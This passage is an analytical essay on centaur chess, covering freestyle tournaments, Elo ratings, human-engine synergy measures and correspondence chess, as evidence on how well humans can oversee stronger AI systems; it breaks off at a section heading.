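# Centaur chess and engine-assisted judgment as evidence on human oversight of stronger AI

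## The question, and how strength and teamwork are measured

In centaur chess, a human and one or more chess programs, called engines, play as a team, and the human makes the final choice of move. Garry Kasparov introduced the idea in 1998, and for some years a human with an engine could beat the same engine playing alone. Engines then became much stronger, until the human's contribution was hard to detect in the results.

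People who work on AI safety are interested in this history because they expect to see the same arrangement elsewhere. A person will have to judge work, perhaps a mathematical proof or a long piece of software, produced by a system that is better at the task, and will have another machine to help. Nobody knows yet how well this will work.

Researchers call the problem, and the methods meant to solve it, scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The experimenters had no system that broadly exceeded human abilities, so they proposed tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided laypeople and the models of the day fail. Participants answered exam-style questions, and questions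 about long texts under a time limit, while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without its help. Human specialists could still do the tasks better than the model, so the result doesn't show what happens when the machine is far ahead of every human.

Machines have been far better than people at chess and Go for years. Chess engines overtook the best players about two decades ago, and in Go the turning point came in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol. Both games also end in an undisputed result and have professionals who have devoted their careers to them. Few other fields combine all these features, as Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out for chess in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*. An experimenter can measure the human, the machine and the pair on the same task,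 and can often check a doubtful move by playing the game on from there.

### What an engine displays

As an engine searches through possible continuations, it keeps updating a short report. *Source code for chess.engine*, from the documentation of the widely used programming library python-chess, lists the usual contents: a score for the position, a best line (the moves the engine expects from both sides), the depth (roughly how many moves ahead it has searched), and sometimes the probabilities of a win, draw and loss. A user can also ask for several lines at once, and the engine then sends each with its own score and depth, as the chess programmer Muller (2020) explains in *multipv UCI question*. The user might see "+0.62, depth 34" and a dozen moves, perhaps with a second line at +0.58, but no reasons for the scores or the moves.

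Engines traditionally gave their evaluations in pawns, so that +1.0 meant an advantage worth about one pawn. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest free engine, have since tied the scale to results, so +1.0 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, the developers fitted the scale to games that the engine played against itself, taking move 32 as the reference point. The evaluation is therefore a forecast of what would happen if two copies of Stockfish finished the game.

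Humans convert advantages much less reliably. The chess site Lichess turns the same evaluation into a winning percentage with a flatter curve, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c)), where c is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn.

At +1.0 the Lichess curve gives 59 per cent. Stockfish playing itself from there wins half the games and draws nearly all the rest, for an average score of about 75 per cent. The Lichess curve does not reach 75 per cent until about +3.0. Stockfish's scale is the right one for judging whether a move is objectively good, but it greatly overstates the chances of a player who has to win the position unaided.

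A human with this display can let the engine search longer, try a reply that worries them to see whether the score changes, or run a second engine and compare. They then choose a move, and any move other than the engine's first choice is an override.

Many overrides do not weaken play. In IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), Frederic Friedel of ChessBase, the company behind the engine Fritz, said that in quiet positions Fritz would rate several moves almost exactly equal and then pick a strange-looking one because it scored "a millionth of a pawn better than the alternatives". A player who chooses a more natural-looking move in such a position overrides the engine without any important disagreement with its evaluation. The number of overrides is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how much the human contributes.

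A human who compares two engines may not be getting two fully independent opinions. According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, the developers trained the engine's neural network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they had rescored with a network from Leela, a rival engine. If Stockfish and Leela agree about a move, some of that agreement may come from the shared training data.

### Ratings, and the distance between engines and people

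Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that goes up and down with results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Put another way, the ratio between the two players' scores is 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiply it by ten. The international chess federation treats the formula as a close approximation, in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, and does its own sums from a printed table. The table in the regulations that FIDE (2023) approved departs from the formula a little at wide gaps:

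| Elo gap | Formula | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 91% | 92% |
| 800 | 99% | 100% |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the same as the chance of winning. A player who scores 76 per cent over a hundred games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48. The distinction matters a good deal when engines are involved, because the strongest engines draw so many games with one another.

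Engines passed the best humans over roughly a decade. In 1997 Deep Blue, a machine that IBM built for the purpose, beat Kasparov, then the world champion. By October 2004 the leading programs were winning easily. At an event in Bilbao that IEEE Spectrum described, the special-purpose machine Hydra and a copy of Fritz running on a laptop each scored 3.5 out of 4 against top grandmasters. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, by 5.5 to 0.5. Fed backwards through the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a gap of a little over 400 points, though six games are far too few to fix such a figure. (In the same year two amateurs with ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament, a timed event in which players may use any help they like.)

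After that, engines competed mostly against each other. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers rated version 11 150 points above the version that had lost a match to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, two years earlier. They also estimated that Stockfish 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would be on a par with the human champion even if he had a thousand times as much thinking time. FIDE requires at least two hours per player for rated games at that level, so if the champion had two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game. Nobody played such a match to test the developers' estimate, but it conveys the gap better than most ratings do.

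Version 12 followed in September 2020, with a neural network for judging positions and a gain of about 130 points (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). Progress since then has been slower and steady. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish rose by 470 points between February 2018 and January 2026 in the fastest games, but by only 268 in the slowest. Extra thinking time seems to narrow the differences between versions. The current release, Stockfish 19 of September 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor in the developers' tests.

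CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May 2026 list for fast games. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was at 2823 in August, according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026). For this gap of 969 points, the formula predicts that Carlsen would draw about one game in 130 and lose the rest.

That subtraction is not valid, however, because engine ratings come from games between programs, as ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns, and human ratings come from games between people. Too few games now connect the two pools to keep the scales aligned. Engine lists also disagree with one another. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on its list for one chess variant with altered starting positions and 3829 on its list for another. The grandmaster and engine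 developer Larry Kaufman compared two of the main lists for standard chess in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* and found that they roughly match near 3500 but differ by some 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of a strong amateur.

A contributor to the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* offers a rule of thumb for converting CCRL ratings to FIDE ratings, which is to multiply by 0.70 and add 840, but calls it useless to extrapolate far beyond the data. Applied to Stockfish 17.1 despite that warning, the rule puts the engine near 3500 on the human scale and cuts the gap to about 670. The Elo formula still gives the engine an expected score of 98 per cent. The capability gap, meaning how far a system exceeds the unaided person who has to judge it, is therefore uncertain by hundreds of points in chess, but this hardly changes the forecast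 for a game.

### Augmentation, synergy and assisted judgment

Claims that humans and machines "work better together" can mean quite different things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two of them. Augmentation is the team's score minus the score of the human alone. Synergy is the team's score minus the score of its better member, whichever that is. With P for performance, H for the human and A for the machine:

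augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent when they saw the AI's answer before deciding. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. Augmentation was therefore 14 points, but synergy was −4, so using the AI alone would have been more accurate. The same experimenters used the same set-up to have people classify pictures of birds, with an AI that was again right 73 per cent of the time. Here the people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90, a synergy of +9. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it. The experiment did not test this explanation for the difference between the two tasks.

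The wider evidence looks more like the hotel-review result. Across 106 experiments, the 2024 analysis found an average augmentation of 0.64 standard deviations and an average synergy of −0.23. Synergy was positive (+0.46) where the human alone beat the AI, and negative (−0.54) where the AI alone beat the human. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found an average augmentation of 0.53 and an average synergy of −0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, with only small human audits, and results varied widely between experiments in both analyses. A more basic weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included a test of the AI alone, so nobody can tell whether there was synergy in the rest.

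In chess, an amateur who copies the engine's first choice on every move plays exactly as well as the engine without judging any of the moves. Augmentation is then very large, but synergy is zero.

Oversight requires a person to judge a system's output. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because an AI system does not share human values. In those cases, people are needed even if the machine scores higher on its own. Oversight then depends on whether a person with machine help can tell the system's good output from its bad output. A verdict reached with this help is an assisted judgment, and the other two measures do not measure its quality.

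Suppose an engine answers a yes-or-no question about chess positions, such as whether White is winning, and is right in 98 cases out of 100. A player who approves every answer is also right 98 times but catches no errors. A second player rejects both wrong answers, but also rejects five correct ones. This player catches every engine error but is right only 95 times, a synergy of −3. Which player is the better overseer depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and working that out requires knowing how often each player misses errors and how often each rejects correct answers.

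The same arithmetic shows why synergy gets harder as the machine improves. Let p be the share of the machine's answers that are right, r the share of its wrong answers that the human rejects, and f the share of its right answers that the human rejects by mistake. On a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the team is right in p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r of all cases. That exceeds p only if

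r / f > p / (1 − p).

The hotel-review AI was 73 per cent accurate, so to improve on its accuracy people had to reject its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones. At 98 per cent accuracy the ratio has to exceed 49, so someone who catches half the AI's errors can reject only about one correct answer in a hundred. Choosing a chess move is even harder, because a player who rightly rejects the engine's move still has to find a better one.

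## Freestyle tournaments, 1998 to the 2010s

### The León matches

Kasparov played the first public centaur match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, over six games with 60 minutes per player in each. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, and both programs could run several engines. The players agreed to consult databases of past games only in games three and four. Kasparov led 2½–1½ after four games (The Independent, 1998), but the match ended 3–3. He then won a five-minute play-off without computers. Polhill (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, called the play-off the only decent chess of the event.

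A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributed the difference to the engines. Both players could use them to check for tactical blunders, which removed his advantage in calculating tactics and let the players concentrate on strategy. He also admitted that the games were far from perfect, because the players had little time to consult the machine.

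The two matches totaled only ten games, too few to support much of a conclusion, and the next León match was not close even though both players had engines. In June 1999 Viswanathan Anand, using Hiarcs 7.32, beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, according to The Independent.

León kept the format for five years, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*, and centaurs played only other centaurs. Because no engine played alone for comparison, nobody can tell from the León games whether, or how much, the grandmasters improved on their engines' play.

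### The PAL/CSS tournaments

From 2005 to 2008, centaurs and unaided engines competed against each other in eight tournaments on the internet chess server Playchess. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for the tournaments, and the German computer-chess magazine Computerschach & Spiele (CSS) organised them with ChessBase. Entrants could consult engines, databases, clubmates or grandmasters, or let an engine play by itself. In most of the events, the best eight or ten entrants from an open main stage advanced to a final.

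Three of the eight tournaments provide the most evidence on how engines performed without human help. In the table, 60 + 15 means 60 minutes per player for the game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Event | Entrants | Time control | Winner | Engines playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2005 | 43 in the main stage | 60 + 15 | ZackS (two amateurs) | One of eight quarter-finalists |
| March–April 2006 | About 150 | 45 + 5 | Zor_champ (Hydra hardware) | Four of eight finalists; best known result third |
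| June 2007 | 112 | 60 + 15 | Rajlich (with Rybka) | Five of ten finalists; first in the main stage, sixth in the final |

Most people expected Hydra to win the 2005 freestyle tournament. The PAL Group was developing the machine, which had beaten Michael Adams by a lopsided score that same month. The group entered two versions. According to the team's account in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the 16-processor version played as Zor_champ with no human involvement, scored 3.5 out of 8 and came 24th. The 32-processor version, Ares01, had some human help, scored 4 and came 16th. It had been installed two days before the event and not fully tested. It is impossible to tell whether Ares01's additional half point came from the human help, the extra processors or chance.

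Dieb Fritz did better on much more modest hardware, an ordinary four-processor server that its owner normally used for design work. It scored 5 out of 8 without human intervention and reached the quarter-finals through a tie-break, then lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with engines, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

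Four days later ZackS, a team with no titled players, won the tournament. Its members were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two friends from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, typical of ordinary club players. They won the qualifying event with 6 out of 7 and the main stage with 6.5 out of 8, each time a full point ahead of the field. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600.

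The second tournament, in the spring of 2006, was faster, and about 150 players from 37 countries took part. Zor_champ won this time. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, calls the winner a team running on the Hydra hardware but doesn't describe what its human members did. The same account had played without a human in 2005. But before the 2007 final, Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) said many people would be watching to see whether an engine-only player would become champion for the first time, so he evidently did not count Zor_champ's victory as a win for an engine alone. How much a person contributed to that victory remains unknown, which makes it poor evidence for either side.

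The second and third places, behind Zor_champ, are more informative because they are the closest the early events came to testing the same engine with and without a human. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master (the title below grandmaster) and the author of the engine Rybka, finished second with his program, helping it in every game. Rybka finished third on its own, with another person merely operating it. The two entries may have had different hardware, and one tournament is little to go on.

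The organisers thought the faster time control had hurt the humans. They planned to return to 60 + 15 for the third event so that, in Nickel's account, people could play "a more constructive role" against the pure engines. In a 60-move game, that gives each side about 75 seconds per move instead of 50.

By June 2007 roughly half of the 112 entrants were letting their engines play automatically. Sujay Jagannathan, who entered as Mission Control, ran Rybka on 32 processors and won the main stage with five wins and three draws. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone, about their share of the field. None of the grandmasters scored the 5.5 points needed in practice to qualify.

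Three weeks later, Mission Control finished sixth in the final. Rajlich won with 6 points out of 9, and three entrants tied for second with 5.5. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, described those three as centaurs too and wrote that a "brute force colossus" like Mission Control had found no answer to their play.

Nickel's crosstable of results makes it possible to check this. By the labels he gave entrants in the main stage, the final had five centaurs and five engines. The centaurs took 15 points from the 25 games between the two groups, or 60 per cent, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 70 points. But the labels are unreliable. Klosterfrau is labelled a centaur, though its human took part in only two of its nine games. Flyingfatman is labelled an engine but switched to centaur play partway through, and Nickel's account of when it switched is hard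 to reconcile with his description of its first game. The centaurs' score rises to 65 per cent if Flyingfatman is counted as a centaur, and falls to 56 per cent if both entrants are counted as engines.

Technical trouble also affected the results. Engines on automatic play crashed or lost their connections so often that the tournament director spent much of his time restarting games, and he had to decide some results himself. Jagannathan had taken similar hardware to the previous final, in March 2007, and come second last. He blamed bugs in the endgame, disconnections and a bad move in his opening book, the prepared list of moves that an engine plays without calculating. An unattended engine with a fault of this kind loses a game it might have won. A person at the keyboard could notice the fault and step in, which is useful but doesn't involve judging chess moves.

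Anson Williams won the seventh event in September 2007. The organisers had planned a slower time control for it, 90 + 30. The eighth, in April 2008, attracted more than 90 entrants and went back to 60 + 15. ChessBase reported that 55 per cent of the main-stage games were drawn, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier events at that speed. The share of games lasting 30 moves or fewer, most of them draws, had doubled to a fifth.

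### How the teams worked

Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, which usually ran Fritz 8, Shredder 8 and Junior 7, and they relied most on Fritz and Shredder. They chose candidate moves, normally three or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then investigated different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, using what they knew about how each program misjudged certain types of position.

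ZackS did much of its work before the games. Stephen said that he had played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server. In the third game of the final, the only decisive game of the four, ZackS chose an opening variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of such games. At move 16 the team played a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. Opening manuals listed the position as acceptable for Black. ZackS still had slightly more time than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes and had to work out his replies during the game. The team had also noticed that Dobrov played the first few moves instantly and then slowed to two or three minutes a move, and concluded that he had run out of prepared moves.

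ZackS overrode their engines at move 23 of the same game, where nearly every engine's top choice was a quiet pawn move, h3. They first moved the queen, reasoning that Black would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns, and played h3 on the next move. In their quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, who played as Rentner2, the spectators' engines recommended a rook move at move 30. ZackS made it at move 33, when the annotator judged it much stronger. In both cases the engines had found a useful move and the humans thought it could wait. Neither annotation includes a check by a later, stronger engine, so these overrides may have been good or merely harmless.

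Cramton and Stephen also claimed to have got round the horizon effect. An engine searches to a limited depth and can badly misjudge a position if the decisive event lies just beyond it. Mission Control searched about 21 half-moves ahead on average (a half-move is a move by one side). A person can enter the first ten half-moves of an interesting line and start an equally deep search from there, reaching 31 half-moves in total. The engine might never have searched that far on its own, because it would have divided its search among all the alternatives.

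Mission Control's loss to Flyingfatman in the 2007 final shows how much a human could contribute by choosing what the machine should search. According to Nickel, Flyingfatman steered the game into a fashionable and very sharp opening, then played a fairly new move that took Mission Control's engine out of its prepared lines. Mission Control kept moving quickly when it needed to search for longer. At move 24, after briefly trying out lines, Flyingfatman found a bishop move that prepared a rook sacrifice. The attack depended on a further sacrifice at move 30, which Mission Control's engine could not yet find. The engine found it a few moves later, after searching for 11 minutes, but by then the position was lost and Mission Control resigned.

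Kosyrev's win over Dieb Fritz was slower. At move 17 the engine pushed a pawn, which left two of its pawns fixed on the same coloured squares as its remaining bishop and in its way. Kosyrev's side exchanged pieces until the bad bishop decided the ending more than 20 moves later. ChessBase's annotator thought that only a human could have planned this, since engines of the time did not make strategic plans that far ahead. He could not know what Kosyrev had foreseen, and no one seems to have checked how an engine would have played Black's moves.

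ZackS also reported where their method failed. In very complicated positions they ran out of time. In their second game against Blauert they could not reach a clear verdict on one line, chose another, and were soon "probably even lost". In the third, "after a little arguing", they missed the best continuation and lost a large advantage. Consulting several engines gave the two players more to consider and more to disagree about, but they still had to decide before their time ran out.

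### Kasparov's claim

ZackS became famous largely through Kasparov's account. Kasparov wrote that the two amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers had outweighed both the grandmasters' chess understanding and the greater computing power of other entrants. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

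The methods ZackS described make this believable. But nobody published a comparable description of how Dobrov and his colleague, or the other grandmasters, worked. Kasparov infers from their losses that their process was inferior.

The final is weak evidence, since ZackS won one game and drew three. The earlier stages are more impressive. According to ChessBase, about half the games at this time control ended in draws. Eight games between equal players then behave like 16 coin tosses, each worth half a point, and a score of 6.5 or better requires at least 13 heads. A given entrant would manage this about once in a hundred tournaments. With 43 equal entrants, somebody would do it in more than a third of tournaments, so the main-stage score alone would prove little. But ZackS had already won the qualifier, so a spectator could have picked them out before the main stage began. Luck alone is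 unlikely to explain both results.

Hardware was unequal, which makes ZackS's result look better in the comparison with Hydra. The effect is harder to judge against the other centaurs. ZackS listed their three computers, but most opponents did not disclose theirs, so no one can separate a team's method from the speed of its machines. ZackS's preparation complicates the comparison further. Thousands of engine games and a strong novelty from a correspondence game may count as good process, but then "process" covers much more than how the players used their engines during a game.

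ZackS's later record was good but not exceptional. They were 33rd in the rating list Nickel published in July 2007 for freestyle players with at least 15 games, with a rating of 2616 after 65 games. Rajlich had 2740 after 62, and by the Elo formula that 124-point gap gives Rajlich an expected score of 67 per cent against them. In the main stage that June, ZackS scored 4 out of 8 and came 54th of 112, though Cramton reached the final of the eighth event under another name. Other teams may have copied their methods by then or bought better machines, so the decline doesn't show that they were lucky in 2005. Still, their record shows that the process argument owes much of its fame to one tournament. A strong player who had written one of the best engines won two of the eight events, but nobody drew a general lesson from his wins.

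### How often luck picks the winner

If ten equally strong entrants play a tournament, each has a one in ten chance of winning, and whoever finishes first does so by luck. A winner's score therefore means little until it is compared with the top score expected among ten equal entrants.

For a game between equals in which a share d of games are draws, the standard deviation of one player's score is

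½ × √(1 − d).

In the 2007 final the draw rate d was 0.62, so the standard deviation from chance was 0.31 points per game and 0.92 over nine games. With that much variation, the best of ten equal entrants would score about 6.0 on average, which is the score Rajlich won with. The ten scores were only slightly more spread out than chance alone would produce, with a standard deviation of 1.05 rather than 0.92. Mission Control finished half a point below the average.

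The centaurs' 60 per cent score against the engines could also be due to chance. Two equally strong groups would produce a lead of that size, in either direction, in about one in seven sets of 25 games. Counting Flyingfatman as a centaur makes chance a less likely explanation, while counting Klosterfrau as an engine makes it much more likely.

A real advantage could also have gone unnoticed. An entrant with a substantial edge, averaging 60 per cent against each of nine equal rivals, would win a final of this kind only about one time in three. Engines could easily have gone without a title by chance. Unaided engines made up half of the finalists in both spring 2006 and June 2007, so even if engines and centaurs had been equally strong, there was a one in four chance that centaurs would win both finals.

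Jagannathan's own results also show the noise. On the July 2007 list, his earlier account, Hercules01, is rated 2570 after 20 games, and Mission Control is rated 2716 after 17. The 146-point difference must reflect both whatever he had fixed and improved in between and luck, which he gave some of the credit.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

A tournament of nine games yields nine results but several hundred moves, so analysing moves can provide a larger sample. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the complete PAL/CSS games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He redid the study after the engine Stockfish 4 was released in August 2013, using it to analyse each position to a depth of 19 and comparing its evaluations with the moves the players had chosen. Each data point covers at least 100 analysed moves, either from one entrant's performance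 in an event or from a ten-game stretch of a long engine match.

Regan used two main measures. The first is the percentage of the player's moves that matched Stockfish's choice. The second is average error, the average number of pawns by which Stockfish rated the player's move below its own choice. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also calculated a scaled version of the error that gives mistakes less weight when the game is already lopsided, because players of all kinds err more in such positions.

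The two measures can rank players differently. Suppose one player agrees with Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.05 pawns on each of the other 30. Another agrees on only 60 but loses just 0.02 pawns on each of the other 40. The first player matches more often but has an average error of 0.015 pawns, against 0.008 for the second. Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal moves lowers the matching score but barely raises the average error.

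Regan compared 850 freestyle data points with about the same number from engines playing alone in 2005 to 2008. If the two groups had been alike, each would have made up about half of the top places. Ranked by matching, freestyle made up 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error, raw or scaled, it made up slightly under half.

This split may have arisen because freestyle players often consulted several engines. A move that Fritz, Shredder and Rybka all choose is more likely to be Stockfish's choice too than a move chosen by one engine, because engines differ in how they rank moves of nearly equal value. If so, consulting several engines made the humans' play more conventional without making their mistakes smaller. Regan does not test this explanation.

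Regan traces the engines' good error scores to matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another. These matches made up half of the engine-only sample and had far lower error than the other engine competitions. They were also much slower. In the matches Regan highlights, an engine had three hours for its first 60 moves, while a freestyle player had between 50 minutes and two hours, depending on the event. The lower error may partly reflect the longer thinking time. The freestyle sample also included the engines that played by themselves in the PAL/CSS events, which dilutes any effect the humans had, good or bad.

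Regan's main caveat was that a team could have scored well simply because its engine resembled the one used to evaluate its moves. The first version of his study, from 2010, used Rybka 3, and many PAL/CSS teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 was a safer choice because only an ancestor of it, under another name, existed at the time of the tournaments. Regan also warned that Stockfish's evaluations were 50 to 60 per cent higher than Rybka's for the same positions, so the scaling he had fitted to Rybka still needed adjusting.

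Stockfish 4, the engine used to judge the moves, also had less time than the players, rarely more than 20 seconds a move on a single processor thread. Regan compares the method to a net, which can be used to compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most of the particles slip through. That is a reasonable defence for ranking large groups of players, but it doesn't help with judging a single override. If a team saw further than Stockfish 4 and rejected its move for good reason, both measures count the decision against the team, so the method would record as errors the cases in which human judgment added the most.

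### Did chess skill help?

If the human's contribution was to judge chess moves, better chess players should have made better centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this with games up to 2017. They took freestyle games from the databases of three organisers, PAL/CSS, Infinity Chess and the correspondence server FICGS. They identified 112 of the players as FIDE members and collected their ordinary tournament games, to compare how well a player's rating predicted results in each kind of chess.

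In 4,929 ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose, roughly as expected. In 905 centaur games, the same difference had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and reduced the chance of losing by about two percentage points. A further statistical test suggested that rating had no meaningful effect, rather than that the sample was too small to detect one.

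The engine's rating made no detectable difference either, probably because the engines varied too little in strength for an effect to appear. The average engine in the sample was rated 3155, and anyone could get a strong one free or cheaply. The result therefore doesn't show that a centaur would do as well with a weak engine. The human ratings varied far more, so the result for humans is more informative.

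Some people were nevertheless consistently better at centaur chess than others. Krakowski and colleagues scored each player on past centaur results and found that a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. These scores were unrelated to chess rating. They interpret the scores as a measure of skill in working with engines, and cite the backgrounds of tournament winners as support. Of 20 winners of centaur or engine tournaments in the sample, they found background information on 12. Ten had studied computing, data science or software engineering and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1994, just below the American expert level.

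But the measure of centaur skill could reflect other lasting advantages, such as a faster computer or a better opening book, which the statistical controls don't cover. Krakowski and colleagues date the first engine tournaments to 2014, so they appear to have counted all PAL/CSS games as centaur games. Yet about half of the entrants in June 2007 let their engines play alone, so those games involved no human judgment that a chess rating could predict.

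Strong players also left centaur chess over time. The average rating in the centaur games fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2008, before most of that decline, and rating still did not predict centaur results. However, most games from that period are PAL/CSS games, so the check does not resolve the classification problem.

The finding and the players' own reports suggest that a centaur did not need to recognise the best move unaided, and that it helped more to know which engine to distrust in a given position, to know which line to examine further, and to prepare openings well. The study compares centaurs only with other centaurs, so it cannot show whether these skills made a centaur stronger than an engine alone.

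### When engines alone drew level

By mid-2007, unaided engines had roughly drawn level with centaurs across the field as a whole in games of about an hour per side. The best centaurs may have kept an advantage for longer. No single tournament marks the change. In the spring 2006 tournament, played at 45 + 5, half the finalists were unaided engines, and Rybka playing alone finished one place behind Rybka playing with its author. In June 2007, at 60 + 15, unaided engines won the main stage, and they qualified for the final about as often as other entrants did. Centaurs did somewhat better in the final, though the margin depends on how two entrants are classified.

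The evidence for that date is thin. It comes from two events in which nobody equalised the hardware or reliably recorded which entrants had human help. Regan's error figures for 2005 to 2008 are consistent with that date, but the freestyle figures also combine entrants with and without human help.

Krakowski and colleagues' data give only indirect evidence for the following years, because engines and centaurs played in separate events and can no longer be compared directly. The engine tournaments ran from 2014 to 2016 and supplied just 122 games to the main analysis. People still chose and tuned the engines but did not intervene in play. Draws made up 77 per cent of the engine games and 54 per cent of the centaur games. Many of the centaur games date from years when engines were weaker, so this difference does not show that humans made the games more decisive.

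The date must depend on the time control in any case. In a 60-move game, 45 + 5 leaves a person 50 seconds per move to notice a doubtful evaluation, explore an alternative and decide. The 90 + 30 planned for the seventh event leaves two minutes. Nickel reported in 2007 that the slower speed "should be in favour of centaurs", though opinions differed. In a poll of freestyle players, 58 per cent said they would enter a tournament with two hours per game. Correspondence players already had days for each move.

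## Correspondence chess and the rise of the draw

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for evidence that a human can still add something to a modern engine. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. The extra time may also favour the human. Alex Relyea, in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, argues that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, but that a person can improve with the extra time. However, almost every game between strong correspondence players now ends in a draw, which makes the results very hard to interpret.

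### How a correspondence player works

ICCF's standard time limit is ten moves in 50 days. Some events allow more time. In one team tournament that ran from 2023 to 2025, each player started with 50 days and gained five more for every move up to move 50, for a total of 300 days for the first 50 moves. A world championship final takes two to three years, and each finalist usually plays 16 games at once.

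Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship final in 2022, describes the tools in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He writes that a player can look up engine evaluations of nearly any opening move in shared online databases and find almost every game an opponent has played. For the middlegame, the player searches millions of games for similar pawn structures. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, counting kings and pawns, a tablebase gives the correct result of any position, because programmers have already worked them all out. Some ICCF events let a player claim a win or draw from the tablebase without playing on (ICCF, *Horst Rittner Team Tournament Final Board 4*).

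Engines do most of the analysis in between. Edwards writes in a magazine article, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), that he has two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He needs both to keep up with 16 games and to have a backup if one fails. He often leaves an engine running on a position for days, and recommends a home generator because a power cut would ruin the analysis.

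The human decides what the engines should look at. *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) interviews Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among American correspondence players, about his routine. He plays out the engine's suggested plan for some moves, assesses the resulting position, then goes back and makes the engine examine alternatives, including his own ideas and moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. To avoid missing any, he lists the candidates in a notepad by type: pawn moves, knight moves, bishop moves. He does not always play the move with the highest evaluation. Morrow, who was still using a computer from 2008, thought that someone who merely copied a good engine could reach "a fairly decent rating" but not the top.

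The engine often offers little guidance. Edwards describes long stretches of a game in which it gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation, and he thinks it "daft" to play the top one just because it is listed first. A human who chooses well among equal moves may set the opponent a harder problem.

### From +12 to a ten-way tie

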